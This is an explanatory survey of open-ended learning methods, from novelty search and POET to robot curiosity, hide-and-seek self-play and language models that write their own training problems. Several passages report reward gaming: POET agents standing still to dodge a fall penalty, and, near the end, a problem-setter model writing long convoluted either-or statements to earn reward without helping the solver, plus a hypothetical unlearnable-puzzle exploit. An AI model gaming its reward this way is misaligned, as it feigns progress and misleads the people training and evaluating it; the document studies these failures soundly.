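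## Evolutionary search that rewards novelty instead of progress

Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates, such as neural networks that each control a robot. A program scores every candidate, copies the best ones with small random changes, discards the worst and repeats. The score, called fitness, normally measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what others have done. Go-Explore's archive of game states developed from this line of work.

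### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the method in full. Someone first has to decide how to describe a behaviour in numbers. For robots in a maze, they used the point where the robot was when its time ran out. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Run every robot and record its end point.
2. Find the $k$ nearest end points, among both the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and average the distances to them.
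3. Add a robot to the archive if this average is above a threshold.
4. Copy the robots with the highest averages, with random changes, to make new robots.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour $x$ with nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Suppose the goal is at (8, 10), just behind a wall. The archive holds the end points (1, 1), (4, 1), (8, 6) and (8, 8), and $k$ is 2. Three new robots finish their runs:

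| Robot | End point | Distance to goal | Two nearest distances | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 7) | 3.0 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 5) | 8.6 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| C | (5, 1) | 9.5 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |

A program that rewards progress would copy A, which is closest to the goal but stuck behind the wall. Novelty search copies B, because no robot has ended near there before. Once B is in the archive, another robot that stops at (1, 5) scores only (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so its descendants have to end up somewhere else to do well. (The example uses ordinary distances, while the experiments used squared ones.)

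### Deception

A problem is deceptive if the steps that raise the score lead away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so you have to push them together to get free. Robot A has the same problem, because it must move away from the goal to get around the wall.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run. The methods otherwise used the same evolutionary algorithm, which started with small networks and gradually added connections.

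| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 solved | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to solve the medium maze, compared with about 56,000 for fitness-based search. In the hard maze, selecting robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random.

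In another experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forward, and a robot that is just starting to develop a stepping rhythm may fall sooner.

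### Novelty in the search, not in the robot

The successful maze robots typically went straight through the maze. Their sensors detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal, but gave them no information about the archive or their novelty scores. The rule that chose which robots to copy favored novelty, so the method doesn't require the robots themselves to seek it. Lehman and Stanley relate the method to curiosity in reinforcement learning, but note that novelty search works "on an evolutionary timescale".

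How this result bears on the necessity claim depends on what counts as the learner. The maze robots didn't learn during their runs. If the learner is the whole search process, it did have a drive toward novelty, and the hard maze shows how badly it could do without one. But the experiment gives no reason to think the agents such a process produces need that drive too.

### Useless variety

The results depend on how the designer describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners could count as identical, so the search could overlook a useful new position. A merely coarse description did less harm, since when they divided the maze into just 16 squares, the search still found solutions but took about three times as long. The description has to separate the behaviours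 that matter, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the problem.

Even a good description can reward pointless variety. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score well by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, although fitness-based search solved it in only 2. In a closed maze, novelty search can also go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

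One remedy they suggest is a minimal criterion, a basic condition that a candidate must meet before it can reproduce. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Jonathan Brant and Stanley that evolved mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes became more varied and complex, and the robots kept evolving to solve them. The experiment used neither a novelty score nor an archive, which counts against the view that novelty needs its own reward. But once a robot had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to solve that maze better.

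Quality-diversity search rewards both variety and performance. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For walking robots, the features might be speed and step length. The program randomly changes a copy of an existing robot, tests it and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The new robot gets the cell if it is empty or if the robot already there performs worse. A slow robot with short steps therefore never competes with a fast one with long steps.

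However, filling the grid takes a great many tests, as Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Empty cells also accept poor candidates. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for hard optimization problems, deals with this by letting candidates compete on novelty only if their quality is high enough.

### Evolving the problems as well

In a fixed maze, there is only so much to discover. POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, evolves obstacle courses along with the two-legged agents that walk them. It starts with one agent on flat ground and repeats three operations:

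- It makes random changes to courses whose agents are already doing well. It keeps a new course only if the agent assigned to it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and gives priority to the most novel courses.
- It trains each agent on its own course, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty of 100 points for falling.
- It tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent when another does better.

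Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on three courses that POET had created and solved: one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. Solving a course requires reaching the end with at least 230 points, but the best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Raising the difficulty step by step toward a chosen course worked for many of the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones.

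Trying agents on other courses was essential to solving the hardest ones. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. A copy of it, placed on a course with small stumps, kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where further training brought it to 349 points. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

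POET doesn't reward its agents for novelty, which only the program that picks the courses measures. These comparisons also left the novelty ranking on, so they are better evidence for varied courses and transfer than for novelty itself. POET also can't keep inventing courses forever, because five kinds of obstacle setting describe every course and each has a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

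### Asking a language model what is interesting

A course with a slightly taller stump is new, but it may not be worth learning. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to choose tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. The idea is that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing can predict what people find interesting, even though nobody has managed to write a formula for it.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that a language model invents and writes as computer code. For each new proposal, the model receives only a small batch of related earlier tasks, because the whole archive won't fit in its input. A further check compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive to judge whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile, much as a researcher with a new idea searches the literature to see whether anyone has already published it.

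This is a more flexible filter than a distance formula, but it could reintroduce the problem that novelty search was meant to solve. Lehman and Stanley argued that useful intermediate steps often look unpromising, and a model that has learned what people already find interesting may reject some of those steps. As in POET, the system that chooses the tasks determines what is worth learning, so the agent doing them can learn from ordinary rewards.

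### Archives of agents and programs

Researchers now use the same methods to evolve software, with a language model writing the changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent modifies its own code. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

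The chance of picking agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test problems it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working agents already made from it. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, although it counts offspring and doesn't measure behaviour. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

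They ran the system for 80 rounds on two sets of programming problems and compared it with versions that lacked parts of this process:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive nearly stopped progress, but much of that loss came from losing the ability to undo bad changes, which has little to do with novelty. A version that could undo them by always returning to the best agent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. The further gain to 50.0% is better evidence that weaker agents are worth keeping. Two ancestors of the final agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, as one would expect if the problem is deceptive. But Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each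 reduced version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested a successor system that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They ran it five times with the archive and five times without. Without the archive, the median score fell from 0.710 to 0.0 for predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, and from 0.372 to 0.116 for designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Both differences were statistically significant, but removing the archive again removed both the variety and the ability to return to earlier versions.

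Other experiments give less support to elaborate archives. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 ways of organizing such a search, using three mathematical problems, four language models and over 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. Choosing among a larger set of top programs didn't significantly improve results. Picking a program from the entire history 20% of the time gave the best overall result, but the advantage wasn't significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Complete systems with a MAP-Elites grid and several separate populations ranked lowest. Since the baseline always kept its best program, these results don't conflict with the finding that a system needs some way to go back. But they suggest that extra mechanisms for maintaining variety often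 aren't worth adding on problems like these.

The range of possible solutions may matter more than the method used to search it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones. One method repeatedly asked a language model for new programs and showed it a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each.

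On one of those problems, where lower numbers are better, all the methods had stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. They describe the open-endedness of current systems as "confined", because people still choose the space the programs search.

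## Robots that choose what to practise

Researchers in developmental robotics try to build robots that acquire skills gradually, as children do. Many defenders of the necessity claim work in this field. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), for example, says that intrinsically motivated exploration should be "an essential dimension for lifelong open-ended learning".

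Choosing what to practise matters more for physical robots, because every attempt takes time. Lehman and Stanley could test 250,000 simulated robots in a maze. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, report that 5,000 movements of a real humanoid robot took about ten hours. At that pace, 250,000 movements would take about three weeks without a break.

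### A robot dog on a play mat

In the 2007 Playground Experiment, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a version with a second, "adult" robot that imitated the sounds the dog made while looking at it.

The dog started with three ready-made movements: turning its head, hitting with a leg, and crouching to bite. Five numbers controlled details such as the head's direction and the strength of the blow. Three sensors detected whether the dog saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of its head. Before each action, the dog predicted what the sensors would register, but it had no built-in information about how its movements affected them. For example, because the swing sensor was in its head, hitting the toy registered only if the dog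 was also looking at it. Almost all random actions had no effect.

The dog chose its actions by learning progress, using the region-by-region error records already described. When a region had collected enough examples, the program split it in two where the results within each part would be most similar, and gave each part its own predictor. The program measured progress by comparing the average of the last 25 or so errors in a region with the same average 15 predictions earlier. The dog typically acted at random 35% of the time.

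In one run, the dog first moved at random and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit and then hit in all directions, without aiming at the toys. It then moved its gaze back and forth around one toy, learned to bite the toy it could bite, and finally learned to hit the hanging one. Nobody had programmed this order, but it matches the difficulty of the activities, since looking has two numbers to adjust, biting three and hitting four.

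A run on the real robot took hours, so the team trained a simulation on several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated dog had a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable hitting in 78% of runs. In 34%, it went through the complete sequence of looking around, then biting and hitting aimlessly, then doing both with good aim. Oudeyer and colleagues explain that robots with identical starting settings can develop differently, and even go through stages in reverse order, because random choices and small physical differences affect where a robot makes progress first.

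The play mat experiment had no comparison group of robot dogs without the drive. The team made that comparison with a simpler simulated robot on wheels, which had to predict its distance from a toy that reacted to its sounds. Some pitches made the toy move at random, others made it jump to the robot, and others made it stand still, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot with the drive avoided the random pitches, learned about the jumping toy first and then moved on to the stationary one. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. In a typical run, however, the two robots' final errors were close, at 0.09 and 0.096. In this simple simulation, the drive made learning much faster but made little difference to what the robot could eventually learn.

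### Setting goals instead of choosing movements

Progress in prediction is a poor guide to what a robot with many joints should practise, because many different movements have the same effect. The robot might learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) give this example in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, and put the limit of the older method, which relies on prediction progress, at nine or ten control variables.

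Their alternative builds on goal babbling, in which the robot picks an effect, such as a position for its hand, and then looks for a movement that produces it. Failed attempts can still be useful, since a robot that tries to push a ball right but pushes it left has learned how to push it left.

Baranes and Oudeyer compared four ways of practising on a simulated arm with 15 joints: random movements, movements chosen by progress in prediction, random goals, and goals chosen by progress in reaching them. After 15 runs of each, they measured how close the arm's hand came to 100 test positions. When the arm could reach almost every goal it might choose, both methods that set goals did better than both that chose movements. Choosing goals by progress worked better than choosing them at random, but choosing movements by progress did worse than moving at random.

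Choosing goals by progress mattered most when the majority of goals were impossible. When the goal area was 100 times the reachable area, random goals mostly sent the arm towards places it couldn't reach, and only the robot that chose goals by progress learned well. At 400 or 900 times, even this method did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goals.

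The benefit of goals also depends on how many joints the robot has. When the goal area was about nine times the area the arm could reach, random movement did better than random goals for much of the training on an arm with seven joints, but random goals did better on arms with 15 or 30.

Baranes and Oudeyer also tried their method on a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors that added about 20% noise to each movement. After 57 goals, the method was concentrating on places the arm could reach. They didn't run the other methods on this arm, so their evidence that goals and progress help comes from simulation.

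### Learning to use tools on a real robot

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) compared such methods on a physical robot. They used six copies of the equipment to collect more data. A humanoid torso sat in front of two joysticks that could move a small toy robot. The toy robot could push a ball, and the ball's movement could produce light and sound. The humanoid had to discover all this by moving its arm. It also tracked eight objects that it couldn't control, some of which moved at random.

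The method that chose by progress repeated four steps:

1. Pick an object, usually one where recent attempts have been getting closer to their goals.
2. Pick a random path for that object as the goal.
3. Find the earlier movement that came closest to producing this path, and try a variation of it.
4. Record what happened to every object, so that the result can help with other goals.

In one attempt out of five, the robot repeated the best earlier movement without variation in order to measure its progress.

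The table shows the percentage of possible positions that each object had reached by the end of the median run. For sound, it shows the percentage of possible pitches reached. Each method had between 6 and 23 runs.

| What the robot practised | Left joystick | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Goals for the ball only | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
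| Random goals for all objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Random goals, object picked at random | 18 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Random goals, object picked by progress | 22 | 18 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Random goals, objects in a hand-written order | 26 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The robot made no progress when it practised only with the ball, because it had to learn to use the joysticks before it could move the ball.

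Setting goals for separate objects produced most of the improvement on the left joystick, raising the score from 4.7% to 18%. Choosing objects by progress added another 4 points. On the right joystick, the two gains were about 10 and 7 points. For sound, at the end of the chain, they were 1.0 and 1.7 points, so choosing by progress contributed more than setting goals did. Choosing by progress helps partly because it avoids objects the robot can't control. Eight of the 15 objects were of this kind, so the robot wasted more than half its attempts when it chose at random. In a simulated version of the task, adding such objects reduced what the robot discovered when it chose at random, but it coped with them when it chose by progress.

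Part of the gain from "setting goals" came from how the robots reused earlier movements. When a goal-setting robot varied a movement, it kept the part before the object began to move and changed only what came after. In a simulated task with a magnetic stick, robots that kept the first part reached 62% of the stick's possible positions, while robots that varied the whole movement reached 13%. Robots that kept the first part but picked objects at random instead of by progress reached 37%. The way of reusing movements, which has nothing to do with motivation, therefore made a bigger difference than choosing objects by progress. The robots with goals for all objects at once also varied the whole movement, so their poor results may not be entirely due to their goals.

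The robots that followed a hand-written order provide the best test of the necessity claim. They practised with the hand, then the joysticks, then the toy robot and so on, without using progress to decide what came next. They did about as well on several objects as the robots with a drive for progress, but worse on the right joystick and sound. In a second test, in a simulated world based on the video game Minecraft, the hand-written order had the higher median score on every object. Forestier and colleagues class this method as extrinsically motivated. A robot evidently does not need a drive for progress if someone already knows a good order, and the drive is valuable mainly when nobody does.

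### Short runs and designed goals

Experiments on physical robots show that these methods can work with noisy motors and a limited number of attempts, but not that learning would continue for years. The runs in the table lasted 20,000 movements, or about 40 hours at the pace of the first experiment. The first experiment had only three runs for most methods, too few to tell whether choosing objects by progress was better than choosing at random.

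The designers also supplied much of what made the goals useful. They gave the robot a system for tracking objects and programmed it to treat each object's path as a separate set of goals. Once it could move every object in every possible way, it would have nothing left to practise. Baranes and Oudeyer suggest that a robot might generate new kinds of goals for itself and choose among them based on its progress. "Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration" addresses part of this problem by having the learner build its representation of possible goals from observations of another agent. This reduces the designer's work, but the learner's possible goals then depend on what it has observed.

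### Drives that come from the user

A robot that chooses its own goals may learn things its user has no use for. *From Language to Drives* tries to prevent this by turning the user's request into drives for the robot. One language model asks the user questions until the user confirms that the model has understood the request. A second model breaks the request into results to achieve and gives each a weight, and a third writes a formula that measures how far the robot is from each result.

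Suppose the user wants a red apple on the right side of the table. The system wrote the drive as

$$d = \max(0,\; 0.5 - x),$$

where $x$ is the apple's position from left to right. At $x = 0.2$ the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple reaches 0.5. The robot still has to find out which actions will reduce the drive.

The researchers tested the system with 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks. Conversation with the user made its descriptions of the tasks much more accurate. Showing it a picture of the desired result reduced the average number of question rounds from 4.5 to 3. Stacking cylinders by size was the hardest task, and the system wrote invalid drives for 6 of its 15 requests.

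In the final test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum. As expected, it needed fewer steps than when it acted on novelty alone, because novelty does not specifically favour putting the cylinder in the box.

These drives are extrinsic by Baldassarre's test because they track progress on the user's goals. The robot's design provides separately for built-in drives to explore and gain competence. The experiment therefore shows that a user's wishes can direct a robot designed for open-ended learning, but it doesn't test whether the robot would keep learning new skills.

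### Robots without a drive to learn

Other robots have gained a wide range of abilities without choosing what to practise. "From Language to Drives" discusses two of them, SayCan and RT-2. SayCan has a library of ready-made skills. A language model ranks them by how well they fit the user's instruction, and a second component estimates which ones would work in the current situation. The robot can carry out long instructions by combining skills. RT-2, from 2023, is a single model trained on internet and robot data. It turns camera images and instructions directly into movements and can handle situations it wasn't trained on.

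These systems are strong evidence that a robot doesn't need curiosity to become broadly capable. Instead, people decide which skills to build and which data to collect. "From Language to Drives" objects that SayCan can't invent goals or add to its library of skills, and that RT-2 has no explicit goals for a person to inspect or adjust. Only the objection to SayCan bears directly on open-ended learning, because hidden goals make a robot harder to control but don't prevent it from learning.

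Baranes and Oudeyer raised a similar difficulty with teaching robots by demonstration. They thought it unrealistic to expect an attentive teacher to be there for every new skill. This limit matters less if people can easily supply new demonstrations and data. To find out whether robots with an intrinsic drive do better than robots taught by people, researchers would have to give both kinds the same body and starting knowledge, let them learn for months, and compare the skills they acquire.

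## Opponents and generated problems in place of curiosity

People can't write exercises for a robot forever, but an opponent that keeps improving can supply new problems without their help. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. A beginner at chess faces another beginner, so it wins and loses often enough to learn what works. As it gets better, so does its opponent. Programs trained this way, with a reward only for winning, have become better than any person at chess and Go.

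Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. And a board game with fixed rules has a limited number of strategies worth learning, so how much a learner can gain from competition depends on how much there is to discover in the game.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of one to three simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers got the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and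 only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Nothing in the reward encouraged agents to explore or to touch the objects. They learned to use them anyway, in six stages:

| Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
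| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible only because a quirk in the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it.

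The experiment is good evidence that a learner can acquire a series of unplanned skills without a reward for learning, but weaker evidence that it can keep acquiring them indefinitely. Baker and colleagues say the game probably has no seventh stage, and fewer stages appeared when they varied the layout less from game to game. The designers also supplied the boxes, ramps and preparation time that made the strategies possible.

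Baker and colleagues then trained agents in the same world with curiosity bonuses and no game. One bonus counted how often each state had been visited and rewarded the rare ones. When the count covered only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved around and pushed the boxes a lot. When the count also covered rotation and speed, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the agents moved less and hardly pushed the boxes. Random network distillation, another bonus, did slightly better than the count over full observations. So in a complicated world, someone had to choose which details were interesting enough to count. Hide-and-seek didn't require this choice, although someone did have to think of a game in which winning takes useful skills. Movement is also a crude measure, since an agent can push boxes without learning anything.

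Five transfer tests gave a better comparison. The researchers trained three groups on new tasks in the same world: agents already trained on hide-and-seek, agents already trained with the counting bonus, and untrained agents. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the counting agents at keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as untrained agents but learned a little more slowly, even though they had built forts in millions of earlier games.

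Most of these tests used only three runs per method, and Baker and colleagues describe the differences as not drastic. They suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused easily. Competition led to more elaborate behaviour than curiosity did, but it gave the agents only a small advantage in learning other tasks.

### One agent that sets tasks for another

In hide-and-seek, harder tasks are a by-product of trying to win. A system can also reward one agent for setting tasks that another finds hard. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), the first agent, Alice, sets a task by doing it, for instance by walking to a key and turning off a light. The second agent, Bob, then has to undo what Alice did or, in a world that can be reset, repeat it. Alice's demonstration ensures that the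 task can be repeated, while undoing it requires actions to be more or less reversible.

If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Take $\gamma$ as 1 and suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps. If Alice does something in 5 steps and Bob needs 12 to undo it, Alice earns 7. If Bob also needs only 5, Alice earns nothing. When Bob fails, the formula counts all the remaining time as Bob's, so Alice earns 75 − 5 = 70 for a five-step task but only 50 − 30 = 20 for a 30-step one. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, which is usually just beyond what Bob has already learned.

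Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that in a simple world with finitely many states and no randomness, this game can settle only when Bob knows the quickest way from every state to every other. Until then, Alice can earn points by setting a route on which Bob is slow. After that, she earns nothing, and no useful tasks are left for her to set.

"Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play" also compares self-play with curiosity bonuses on target tasks. In a long hallway, self-play did about as well as a bonus for rarely visited states. When Alice moved at random, Bob learned much less, because Alice never set long journeys. Self-play also roughly matched two exploration methods on a task where a car has to build up speed to escape a valley. On a task with a swimming worm, it earned reward sooner than those two methods but ended at a similar level. In part of the strategy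 game StarCraft, it beat a count-based bonus. The car and worm comparisons don't count the steps spent on self-play, so they show that self-play reduces practice on the target task, but not that it reduces total practice.

### Filtering tasks by difficulty

A training program can also pick suitable tasks from a huge supply without a second agent to invent them. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each XLand task combines a landscape, up to two other players and a goal for each player, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An agent earns a point for every step at which its goal is met.

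Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for any given agent to learn from. The training program therefore generates candidate tasks, tests them against the agent's current ability and keeps only the suitable ones. It also adjusts the mix of tasks during training to improve the scores of a population of agents on a separate set of validation tasks.

Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. With a changing mix, the final agent scored at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including games of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played. Stooke and colleagues found that the changing mix was particularly important, but the agents also kept improving because each generation learned from the one before and the learning objective changed between generations.

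The trained agent often experimented in unfamiliar tasks until it reached a state that met its goal, then stopped. This looks like instrumental curiosity, because the agent explored only as long as it needed to. AdA, XLand's 2023 successor, also favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, but its novelty eventually began to level off.

### Language models that write their own problems

In 2025, researchers began to apply the same idea to language models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The solver might have to predict a program's output, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program in a Python interpreter shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the answer is right.

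The model earns 1 point for a correct solution. To score a puzzle, the training program has the model attempt it several times and computes the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward for writing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Puzzles that the model always solves or always fails earn no reward, because the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and on these puzzles no attempt is better than another.

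*SCOPE*, a self-play system unrelated to the optimization method of the same name, uses a different formula. Its problem-setter writes open-ended questions about documents, and a fixed copy of the model grades the answers. With $s$ as the average grade, the reward for difficulty is $1 - |s - 0.5|/0.5$. The two formulas can give very different results:

| Solve rate or average grade | *Absolute Zero* | *SCOPE* |
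|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for puzzles that the solver almost always gets wrong, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In *SCOPE*, the best problem is one on which the solver gets half marks.

R-Zero, also from 2025, uses separate copies of a model as problem-setter and solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains that each copy stays frozen while the other trains. R-Zero has no interpreter to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and trains the solver on problems of intermediate difficulty, as Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe in *J-Zero*. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on a problem, R-Zero treats that mistake as correct.

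These methods can work well over short runs. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code puzzles it generated itself, which raised its average maths score by 10.9 points. The same method raised the score of a version specialized in code by 15.2 points. On coding and maths combined, their best model beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by 1.8 points. This stage of training used no human-written problems, but the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Later systems have extended the approach to games, agents and, in *LongZero* (2026), reasoning over long texts.

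### Why runs stall

A solver soon outgrows a problem-setter that doesn't learn. In *SCOPE*, training with a frozen problem-setter produced no further improvement after the first of three rounds. But a problem-setter that learns may find ways to earn reward without teaching the solver anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently clever problem-setter will always have such strategies, and that some of them also apply to *Absolute Zero*. Chess doesn't have this weakness, because a player can beat a good opponent only by playing well.

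Suppose a program scrambles a number so thoroughly that the solver can't follow the steps, and the solver must say whether the result is odd or even. The solver will guess right half the time. The *SCOPE* formula gives the maximum reward at a solve rate of 0.5, so such puzzles would keep earning it even though the solver never improves, as in the noisy TV problem.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed a problem-setter gaming its reward in a long training run. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical problems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove theorems. A second copy, the problem-setter, wrote an easier, related problem for each unsolved one. A third copy, the judge, rated the new problem's relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward was the judge's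 rating multiplied by a difficulty score, which was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30%.

Without the judge, the problem-setter increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of its problems had "either-or" conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, which gave it more problems to train on, but they didn't help it solve the problems the researchers cared about.

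Removing the judge did less damage than these figures suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of problems each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. Showing the problem-setter an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the judge and the unsolved problem, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set. Freezing the problem-setter gave a result in between, because the solver quickly learned to solve everything the problem-setter wrote.

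After 200 rounds, the full system had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts at each. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem by then and had trained on its successes, so the result doesn't show that it had become better at mathematics than the larger one. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved.

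The solver can also cause a run to stall. With one common training method, its attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so they tended to all succeed or all fail. Solve rates then clustered at 0 and 1, where the problem-setter gets no reward, so the problem-setter stopped learning too.

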